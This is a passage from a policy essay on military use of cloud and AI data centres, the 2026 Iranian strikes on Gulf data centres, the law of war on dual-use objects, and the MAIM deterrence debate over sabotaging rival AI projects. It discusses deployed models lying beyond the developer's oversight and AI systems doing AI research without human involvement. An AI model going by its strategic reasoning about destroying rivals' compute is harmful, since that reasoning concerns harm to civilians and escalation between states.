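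These sums are small for the companies involved. Brookings cites analysts who expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027. The comparison is rough because one figure covers several years of purchases under a single contract and the other covers construction, but the armed forces are clearly a minor customer of the commercial cloud. Destroying a large part of it would therefore mostly hurt everyone else.

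The number of companies involved is likely to grow. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the current contract, wants the next one to include firms beyond the big four. It would add smaller providers, software sellers and portable data centres that can work with poor connections.

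The Pentagon's supplement to the federal contracting rules, known as DFARS, includes a standard contract clause, *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services*, that requires a cloud company to keep government data within the United States or its outlying areas unless the data is on the department's premises. The underlying policy, *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, allows exceptions if the official responsible for authorising the system agrees. The contracting officer must then notify the company in writing.

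The rule matters for any bargain about sparing civilian computing because an enemy who wanted to destroy the cloud servers holding American military data would normally have to attack American territory, a far graver step than attacking a commercial site abroad. But outsiders cannot know which exceptions officials have granted, and the rule does not bind other countries' armed forces. Israel's Defence Ministry, for example, uses a government cloud that Amazon and Google provide. The rule also covers only government data, so it would not by itself stop a company from training a model overseas and then selling it to the Pentagon. This could matter in practice, since President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

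Within the United States, much defence work runs in regions that other customers can't use. Microsoft reserves two regions for the Defense Department, with data centres in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia. Amazon also has regions for the Pentagon alone but does not publish their locations, and Oracle runs Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. But according to The Intercept, Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and smaller networks with no internet connection, depending on how sensitive the data is.

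The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, exaggerates when it says that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". Microsoft's reserved regions are such a boundary, and Microsoft publishes their names. The institute is more convincing when it points out that military networks depend on the same commercial power supplies as industry, because a reserved region still needs electricity. Its article argues for more spending on the resilience of American data centres, but an enemy looking for a reason to attack commercial ones could quote it.

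### Frontier models in military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and that the models' uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude was also available through Maven, a system Palantir runs for the Pentagon that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

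In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic won its challenge in a California federal court in August, but ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost a separate case in September.

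The Pentagon had already found other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to put frontier AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply both models and the computing they run on, so the Pentagon could use secure cloud systems it already had (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic, and that he expected to finish the move by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, to newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off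 Anthropic by October*).

Far more people use frontier models for unclassified work. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It offered Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in late August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The number of users is a poor measure of military importance. One official told Vincent that he could do work at home in 20 minutes, using a Claude subscription he paid for himself, that took four hours on government systems.

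### What is known about China

The Chinese government has long encouraged companies and the armed forces to share technology under its policy of military-civil fusion. Since 2022 it has also steered new data centres towards eight national hubs. The western hubs have cheaper power and are meant largely for work that can tolerate delay, while those near the big eastern cities handle work that needs a quick response. The plan resembles the American split between remote campuses and data centres close to users.

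The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes the boldest claim about sharing. It says that China's 2024 plan for a national computing network includes more than 300 new data centres that combine commercial and defence functions, and that the state electricity company runs power corridors for both computing and military command. It cites no source for either statement, and the first describes a plan, not finished buildings. The institute also argues for protecting American capacity, and a formidable Chinese system helps that argument. The figure may be right, but the evidence is too weak to support decisions about targets.

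There is better evidence that private Chinese companies supply the armed forces. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and found that private technology companies were prominent among the suppliers. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing is an accusation by a rival government, and Tencent called it a mistake. Neither the contracts nor the list shows where any computing takes place. A company that sells software to a military unit may install it on the unit's own machines.

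Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese armed forces had adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta had trained and released for anyone to download, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them. Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was. The original model came from China's main rival, so bombing a data centre in China would not have hit the place where it was trained.

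Outsiders can measure the Chinese buildings much as they measure American ones, and the Maryland and Sandia researchers estimated power, water use and floor space for frontier sites in both countries. It is harder to tell what the Chinese buildings are used for. A Chinese planner can read Microsoft's own description of its reserved military regions, as well as sworn statements in American lawsuits about how the Pentagon runs its models. An American planner who wanted to spare civilian computing in China would have less published information.

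### Four degrees of sharing

Military and civilian users can share a company, a site, the machines themselves, or a model that developers train in one place and soldiers use in another. These arrangements differ in how much an attacker could learn from outside and how much the company would be able to tell the attacker.

| What they share | Example | What an outsider could observe | What the provider may not know |
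|---|---|---|---|
| The same company | Amazon serves the Pentagon and online shops | Contracts and company announcements | Which commercial customers do defence work |
| The same site | Reserved and ordinary halls on one power supply | Buildings, substations, cooling, and sometimes a region's name | How far outages outside its fence would reach |
| The same machines | Defence work on Google's public cloud | Almost nothing | What a customer's programs are for |
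| A model trained elsewhere | Claude, trained partly in Indiana, on a military network | Press reports and developers' announcements | Where copies are, and what users ask them |

Sharing a company is the easiest kind of sharing to observe and the least informative. The JWCC contract is public, and it shows that Amazon works for the Pentagon but not whether a particular Amazon building is used for that work. If a government treats the company's name as sufficient evidence of military use, it will suspect everything the company owns, including servers used by hospitals in countries that are not at war. Iran came close to this in March 2026, when a news agency linked to its government published a list of American companies' data centres as enemy infrastructure.

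Military halls on a site shared with civilian users may be entirely separate inside but look like their neighbours from the road. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then its best model, in Microsoft data centres in West Des Moines, in the same metropolitan area as one of Microsoft's cloud regions reserved for the military. This does not show that the two kinds of work ever shared a building, but an attacker who knew only that a defence region was near Des Moines could not have been confident of hitting the right building.

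Companies deliberately conceal which data centres do military work. Amazon keeps the locations of its Pentagon sites secret because publishing them would give an enemy a target list, but the secrecy leaves its ordinary data centres under suspicion. Pechorkin made a similar complaint in 1963 about the secrecy of American weapon sites. Publishing the locations would protect civilians only if the enemy meant to spare them, so a company that doubts this has good reason to keep the locations secret.

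An attack could also harm civilians by damaging equipment the halls share. A reserved region and a commercial one may depend on the same substation, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the wait for a new large transformer at more than two years. In October 2025, a fault at one of Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government services.

When military and civilian AI work share machines, nothing outside the building reveals it. Suppose the Indiana campus held its estimated 471,000 processors, counted as equivalents of one high-end chip, in standard cabinets of 32. It would have about 14,700 cabinets using roughly 51 kilowatts each. If a military job replaced other work on 100 of them, it would use about 5 megawatts, or 0.7 percent of the site's power, and an outsider measuring heat or electricity would notice no change. Work can also move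 between machines in minutes, so good intelligence about a building may be out of date by the time anybody acts on it.

A cloud provider knows which account is using which servers and how much computing it consumes, but it may not know whether a program is sorting payroll or selecting targets, especially if the customer encrypts the data or is a contractor with an ordinary commercial account. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". The site had earlier reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their services. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that no public information shows whether the Amazon data centres that Iran struck were contributing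 to military operations.

A trained model can leave the campus that produced it. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In the case that Anthropic won in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, neither side disputed that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic can't see the users' prompts, and it can't alter a deployed copy or shut it down. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The limits it wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce.

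The other court took a wider view of the developer's influence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed copy, but the appeals judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two courts' views are easier to reconcile than their verdicts, because Anthropic can't access a classified network, but whoever trains the next version of the model shapes what the network will run next.

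What an attacker would gain by destroying the Indiana campus depends on timing. An attack during the war with Iran, when American forces were reportedly using Claude to speed up their air strikes, would not have stopped the copies already on military networks, though it might have delayed a better model. By September most of the classified work had moved to other developers' models, and the campus no longer helped to produce the Pentagon's main AI model. The change came from a contract dispute, and an enemy watching the campus from above would have seen no difference.

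## The attacks on Gulf data centres in March 2026 and the law on shared targets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states that host American bases, and on 1 March some of the drones hit two data centres that Amazon runs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The Iranian commanders who chose these targets probably knew little more than any other outsider about what the rented computers inside were being used for.

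### The damage in the Gulf and in Tehran

The drones started fires, and the authorities cut the power. Firefighting water then ruined more equipment. In Bahrain, another drone came down near a third Amazon site and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, leaves open whether Iran was aiming at that site or at something else nearby.

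Two buildings mattered so much because of how Amazon arranges its regions. It divides each one into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not stop them all. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says that losing a single data centre would hardly matter, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that the drones hit two of the three Emirati zones and left both badly impaired.

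About 60 Amazon services failed at first, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Customers of banks, payment companies and food-delivery apps lost access. In the first days, AP described the disruption as localised and limited, which was reasonable because at the time most people expected Amazon to repair the sites within weeks.

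Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an Amazon site at the start of April and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, Ground News' summary of press reports. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The UAE denied the attack on Oracle. Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region went offline in April after a second zone failed. According to Altawell (2026), *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, the Guard claimed on 21 July to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but nobody could independently verify this. If the claim was true, the missiles hit a region that had served no customers for three months.

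On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The company said it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain (Geo News (2026), *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*). More than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reprinted from *The Wall Street Journal*.

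Amazon said that most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copies, so the permanent losses fell on those who had kept no copy elsewhere. The UAE normally restricts companies from sending data abroad and let some of them do so only after the attack, which suggests some customers were exposed because they had followed the rules. An armed force that plans for war is less likely to keep the only copy of its data in one place.

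On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, one of Iran's large state banks. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the site held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard and the regular army. The strike disrupted military pay and, at least for a time, stopped the bank's online service. The Asia Society describes it as a US-Israeli missile strike on the bank's digital security centre over the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military. Within eleven days, both sides had hit computers that ordinary people used for banking.

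### The reason Iran gave

Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, said on Telegram that Iran had carried out the March attack "in order to identify the role" that the sites played in helping its enemies' armed forces and intelligence services. The wording comes from a machine translation quoted in TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. Just Security's two lawyers took "identify" literally and found it hard to see how anyone could learn what a data centre did by attacking it. They added that the law requires an attacker to establish this before the attack.

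The translation may be unfair to Fars. The Intercept's paraphrase, that Iran wanted to highlight the centres' military role, makes more sense. But drawing public attention to that role is a political purpose and would not give Iranian forces any advantage in the fighting. Under either reading, Iran did not name a military user, system or operation that the two Emirati sites supported.

The Guard changed its explanation in the spring. In a statement on 2 April, quoted in IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (2026), it called the attacks a response to "the killing of Iranians" and said they were meant to disable "the terror machine". It had earlier threatened 18 American companies and told their employees to leave their workplaces to save their lives. Retaliation does not make a civilian building a lawful target.

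Iran's claim has some basis, since the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon. But Just Security, like UNIDIR, found no public information that any armed force was using these particular sites. The sites probably held little American military data, because an American rule normally keeps it on American soil. Klonowska and Schmitt thought running AI models, where delays matter, was a more plausible use, but they had no evidence of that either. Other armed forces in the region might also have been customers, and Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish.

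### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war applies equally to both sides, so the legality of Iran's strikes does not depend on who was to blame for the conflict. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but they are bound by customary law, which contains much the same rules.

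Everything that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. Under the treaty definition, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks meets the first requirement by its nature, but a commercial data centre can normally meet it only by its current use or by its purpose, meaning what its operators intend it to do later.

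A data centre must itself be in military service to be a lawful target, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a centre clearly contributes to military action if it stores military intelligence or runs AI for military planning, and clearly does not if it only keeps personnel files on civilian park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Authorities disagree about how close the connection must be. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", but a study group of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. The Pentagon's wording would make many more data centres lawful targets.

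The test of military advantage should rule out more attacks. A commander may not attack for a gain that is only possible or speculative. Cloud computing complicates this test because customers can run their work somewhere else. UNIDIR says that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backup arrangements. Just Security's analysis likewise treats destroying one of several copies as a definite, though small, advantage. This seems generous to attackers. If an army's programs restart in another region within minutes, its enemy has gained very little, and that should not count as a definite advantage.

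The timing of military use also matters. According to Just Security's analysis, having trained a model before it went to war is not enough to make a data centre a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, applied the same rule when The Intercept asked him about the Indiana campus where Anthropic trained Claude. He thought the campus could become targetable if it were training the model that was in use in military operations, for example to improve how it classifies objects. A harder case is a campus training the next version of a model that the developer has already promised to the armed forces. An attacker could argue that the campus's purpose is therefore military. Klonowska and Schmitt would require near certainty about future military use, and the attacker's argument would be harder to sustain if the model were general-purpose and also served millions of civilians.

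Bank Sepah raises a different problem because its military connection was public and fairly specific, but paying soldiers contributes to fighting only indirectly. The Pentagon's manual counts objects that help an enemy sustain a war as military objectives, and American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's cash stores in Iraq on that basis. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, and many governments reject this reading as too broad.

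| Question | Amazon's sites in the Gulf | Bank Sepah's site in Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Did an armed force use it? | No public evidence | Reportedly, to store salary data |
| Did that contribute effectively to military action? | Unknown | Yes on the American reading, doubtful on the ICRC's |
| Did destroying it offer a definite advantage? | Unknown, and small if work could move elsewhere | It disrupted pay, but the effect on the fighting is unclear |
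| Which civilians depended on it? | Customers of banks, payment firms and delivery apps | The bank's ordinary customers |

An attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's manual now tells commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective, though until 2023 it denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Few commanders are ever certain, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that how much doubt the law allows depends on the value of the target, the chance of success, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. For the Emirati sites, the harm from a mistake was large, and Iran has shown no evidence of military use. They conclude that Iran broke the ban on attacking civilian objects if the centres had no military use and were not almost certain to have one.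 Publicly known facts make a violation the likelier conclusion, but Klonowska and Schmitt did not claim to know the facts well enough to reach it.

### How to count harm inside a shared building

If Iran had been right that American forces were running operations from a few server cabinets in an Abu Dhabi data centre, the building would have been a dual-use object, one that serves both military and civilian purposes. Most lawyers agree that the whole building then becomes a military objective, but they disagree about whether an attacker must still count the harm to its civilian parts.

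Two further rules apply to that harm. Under the proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, damage to its civilian parts does not count under either rule, while the ICRC holds that it does.

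Suppose an air force uses five of the 100 server cabinets in a hall. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker must consider the staff in the building and the houses next door, but not the loss of the 95 civilian cabinets. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must weigh that loss against the gain from destroying the five. If it could disable the five by hacking, or by striking only one end of the hall, it would have to do that instead. The American view is easier to apply during a war because an attacker rarely knows which cabinets are whose. But under that view the attacker has no reason to find out, and the smaller the military share of a building, the more civilian damage is left out of the count.

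Even on the ICRC's view, an attacker might not have to consider much of the harm done in the Gulf. Everyone accepts that an attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm that follows indirectly from an attack, such as patients dying because a hospital's systems fail. Inconvenience does not count. Klonowska and Schmitt say that if people in Dubai could not reach their bank accounts, this would matter only if it led to something physical, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts when nothing has physically broken, or whether data is an "object" that can be damaged. The most lasting harms to Amazon's customers were six months without service and the permanent loss of data. Klonowska and Schmitt wrote in March, before anybody knew that the data was permanently lost, and they did not address the status of data.

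Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, argues that governments have stretched the dual-use category so far that it endangers civilians. "The Dangerous Rise of 'Dual-Use' Objects in War", which she wrote with the journalist Azmat Khan and the law professor Mara Revkin for the *Yale Law Journal* in 2025, draws on the American-led air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The treaties recognise no dual-use category and class every object as either civilian or a military objective. In practice, once a commander has found some military use for a bridge, a power station or an apartment block, the label makes it easier to attack the object and to overlook its civilian users.

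Hathaway's evidence comes from one air campaign by countries that kept records, and cannot show how Iran chooses its targets. But her argument applies strongly to cloud computing. A bridge carries a few thousand people across one river, whereas a cloud region may serve a whole country's banks and shops, and one military customer could be enough to make the facilities they all depend on a lawful target. Iranian writers have used this reasoning, including at the news agency Mehr News. Its article *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure") argues that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims no longer has the immunity of a civilian installation. The article also notes that the AI campus OpenAI and its partners are planning near Abu Dhabi is not far from Al Dhafra air base, which hosts American troops. Being near a base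 does not make the campus a military objective, though it might make it easier for an attacker to present it as one.

Governments that use commercial data centres must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three ways to do this. A government can keep its military work out of commercial data centres, as South Korea did when it built a separate one for defence. It can use commercial suppliers but physically separate the military machines, as with the portable data centres that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. Or it can share buildings but avoid those that hold health or banking data. Israel has argued that it needs the large companies' advanced chips, which its own facilities cannot match. That is a real military reason, and the law allows for it, because what is "feasible" depends partly on what a military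 operation needs to succeed.

The law also leaves neutral countries exposed. UNIDIR points out that an army's data and programs may be hosted in countries that have no part in a war, so an enemy trying to cut the army off from them could feel compelled to strike far from the fighting. The legal position of data-centre staff is not entirely clear either. They are civilians, but they could lose their protection if keeping a military system running counted as taking a direct part in hostilities.

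### A military strike or an attack on the economy

Most outside observers thought that the attacks were at least partly economic. Iran was also firing at its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) described the attacks on data centres as part of an Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic pain. The analysts cited by Kahn (2026) in *Fortune* stressed instead that AI was becoming strategically important, which would make the computers that run it a natural military target.

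The governments under attack said less about motives. Bahrain spoke of aggression, and the UAE's foreign ministry did not answer *The Wall Street Journal*'s questions. Emirati officials had reason to play down the damage because they were trying to attract foreign investment. The planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion, based on the *Journal*'s estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI, its first intended tenant, had not signed a lease by September, according to people familiar with the project.

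Amazon publicly avoided the question of motive and called the damage a result of the conflict. It gave customers billing relief and promised to stay in Bahrain. In August, both Amazon and Microsoft said they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the security company Infoblox, compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The companies' plans for Saudi Arabia suggest that the attacks had not yet deterred them, though they might have built more otherwise.

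American commentators disagreed about who had blurred the line between civilian and military targets. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that wants fewer American military commitments abroad, argues that Washington made Gulf data centres dual-use. This claim goes beyond the public evidence about the sites Iran hit. Harding wanted the United States to announce that it would treat an attack on a critical American company as an attack on the country, without saying which companies it considered critical. She also wanted the government to share more intelligence with the companies and to consider acting as a backup insurer. An Iranian list published on 11 March had named 29 facilities in four countries, belonging to seven companies that included IBM and Nvidia as well as the cloud providers. The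 announcement might deter Iran from attacking these facilities. But Harding also described technology companies as "on the front lines" and valued their support for the armed forces, which is close to Iran's case for attacking them.

Later Iranian threats were more openly economic. Iran and the United States had signed an agreement in June to end the war, but it soon broke down, and the United States kept up a naval blockade and occasional strikes. In October Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) warned that another American attack would put data centres and undersea cables at risk. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" and that attacks on the data centres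 would leave no American family's wealth untouched. IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* adds that he predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. Rezaei named no sites and did not say that Iran had ordered an attack.

Rezaei had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to deter a new American offensive, and his words do not establish why other Iranians chose their targets in March. They do show that a senior official was willing to threaten these buildings for the wealth they represented, without claiming that the computers helped the American armed forces. An attack for that reason would fail the legal test, because frightening investors is not a military advantage.

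Iran has probably threatened much more than it can carry out. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about six analysts consulted by CNN expected a sustained campaign to seriously harm Gulf economies but not to bring down the American one, since data centres elsewhere could take over much of the work. Amazon's customers moved work elsewhere in much the same way after March. The Gulf states have about 115 data centres, and a country whose banks and public services depend on nearby ones could still suffer badly.

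Emirati officials have discussed putting new data centres underground and placing anti-drone defences beside them. Both measures would make an attack harder, but they could also make a civilian site look more like a military one in satellite photographs. Mehr News reports that the UAE has already begun to move from one huge campus towards smaller, better-protected sites farther apart.

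## Whether a promise to spare the civilian economy would be believed

Iran attacked data centres without offering to leave any others alone. Such an offer would matter most between the United States and China, since each could do the other enormous harm and would have reasons to keep a war limited. Strategists have argued since 2025 about whether the two countries will attack each other's AI projects. Some of their proposals would work only if a government could tell a dangerous AI project from ordinary business running on similar machines.

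### MAIM and the advice to build away from cities

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They defined superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all intellectual work. They argued that the only state to have it might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, at first by covertly interfering with training and in the last resort by destroying data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and thought it could deter bids for AI dominance, much as mutual assured destruction deters nuclear attack.

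Some of their advice on keeping MAIM stable resembles the no-cities doctrine. They pointed out that the nuclear powers had put missile silos far from large cities, and recommended building large AI data centres in remote places so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. They also hoped that inspections would help governments avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer AI services. Under MAIM, however, the attacker would spare civilians because harming them serves no purpose, whereas McNamara wanted the rival to spare American civilians in return.

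Companies already follow some of this advice because energy is cheaper in the countryside. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College report in a Modern War Institute article that companies plan to put 67 percent of new American data centres in rural areas. Distance from cities also protects people better than it did with missile silos, because a conventional missile can wreck a data centre without causing fallout.

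Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered several critics of MAIM. They stressed that it works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. "Pre-emption" is a questionable word here, because bombing a data centre over what its owner might build there is closer to preventive war, which Sokolovsky accused McNamara of planning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is itself coercive, so sabotage counts as self-defence.

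They also write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This distrust makes any promise to limit the sabotage harder to believe. If Beijing cannot trust an American assurance about superintelligence, it may also doubt an American promise to bomb only AI projects. But a promise to spare the civilian economy is easier to check, because a government can see during a war whether its banks are still running. Nobody could test a promise about superintelligence until its owner had the power to break it.

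### Objections to MAIM

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied to MAIM in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025). Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three analysts argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A government that expected an attack might also rush to finish its AI project first. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

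Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a rival can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A government can also usually tell who fired a missile, but it may not be able to trace a cyberattack. Governments regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would require them to reverse that judgement. Wildeford and Delaney think China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

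They support this with the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which, by their account, allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, use similar American statements to argue that a deterrent threat can work without a precise red line, because nobody has wanted to find out how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear reply. Both points can be right. A cautious rival stays well clear of a vague line, which helps a threat, but the rival has to know where the line is to see whether an attacker has kept a promise of restraint.

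Even a clear line would be hard to police. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proponents of MAIM admit. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. But satellite photographs would not reveal a recursion, because it is a way of using chips.

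Some critics think sabotage would be dangerous but do not rule it out. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM could slow AI development peacefully only if governments already believed that rivals would sabotage their projects or escalate. They expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and methods will make powerful models easier to build. But they point out that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

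### How much delay an attack would buy

The objections do not settle whether destroying data centres would achieve much. One analyst has tried to estimate this with a quantitative model published online. It projects the growth of American and Chinese compute and assumes that more compute speeds up AI research. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack. A hypothetical attacker then destroys between 50 and 90 percent of a country's compute, once or repeatedly, and in some versions also attacks chip production. The analyst assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever is needed to rebuild.

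A single attack on existing data centres made little difference to the date of superintelligence, even when it destroyed 90 percent of the compute. Attacks on chip production caused delays up to nearly ten times as long, but they worked best early, when governments would have the least evidence to justify them. An attack in the last year before superintelligence did not delay the rival by more than three years in any scenario.

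A simpler calculation, which is not part of the model, shows why one attack achieves so little. Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months and an attacker destroys a fraction d of it. If new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, the country is back to its former total after

t = T × log₂(1 + d)

If compute doubles every 12 months, a country that loses 90 percent of its compute recovers its former total in about 11 months. Three years after the attack, it has 89 percent of what it would otherwise have had. This assumes that the factories survive and that someone will still pay for new buildings. The analyst acknowledges that investors might refuse, but thinks a government might pay instead if it considered AI important enough for an enemy to attack.

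The model's most important result for a bargain is that an attack can leave the victim's leading AI project with more computing power than it had before. The analyst assumes that the government seizes 90 percent of the surviving computers and gives them to that project. If the project had a quarter of the country's compute before an attack that destroyed half of it, it would end up with 45 percent of the original total, nearly twice what it had before. An attacker who spared commercial data centres would therefore leave the rival the machines it would use to rebuild.

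These results depend on uncertain forecasts and on the assumption that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. The model also covers only attacks on compute. It suggests that an attack would have to hit several dozen targets, fewer than Mazarr's hundreds but still a large attack on a nuclear power's homeland.

### Where the attacker could draw the line

Suppose that a government at war announced that it would attack only certain computers and would leave the rest of the economy alone as long as its rival did the same. It could offer to strike:

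- only military computing, sparing commercial data centres that do no military work;
- only frontier training campuses, sparing all other data centres;
- all large AI sites, whether they train models or serve customers, sparing the ordinary computing of banks, hospitals and shops.

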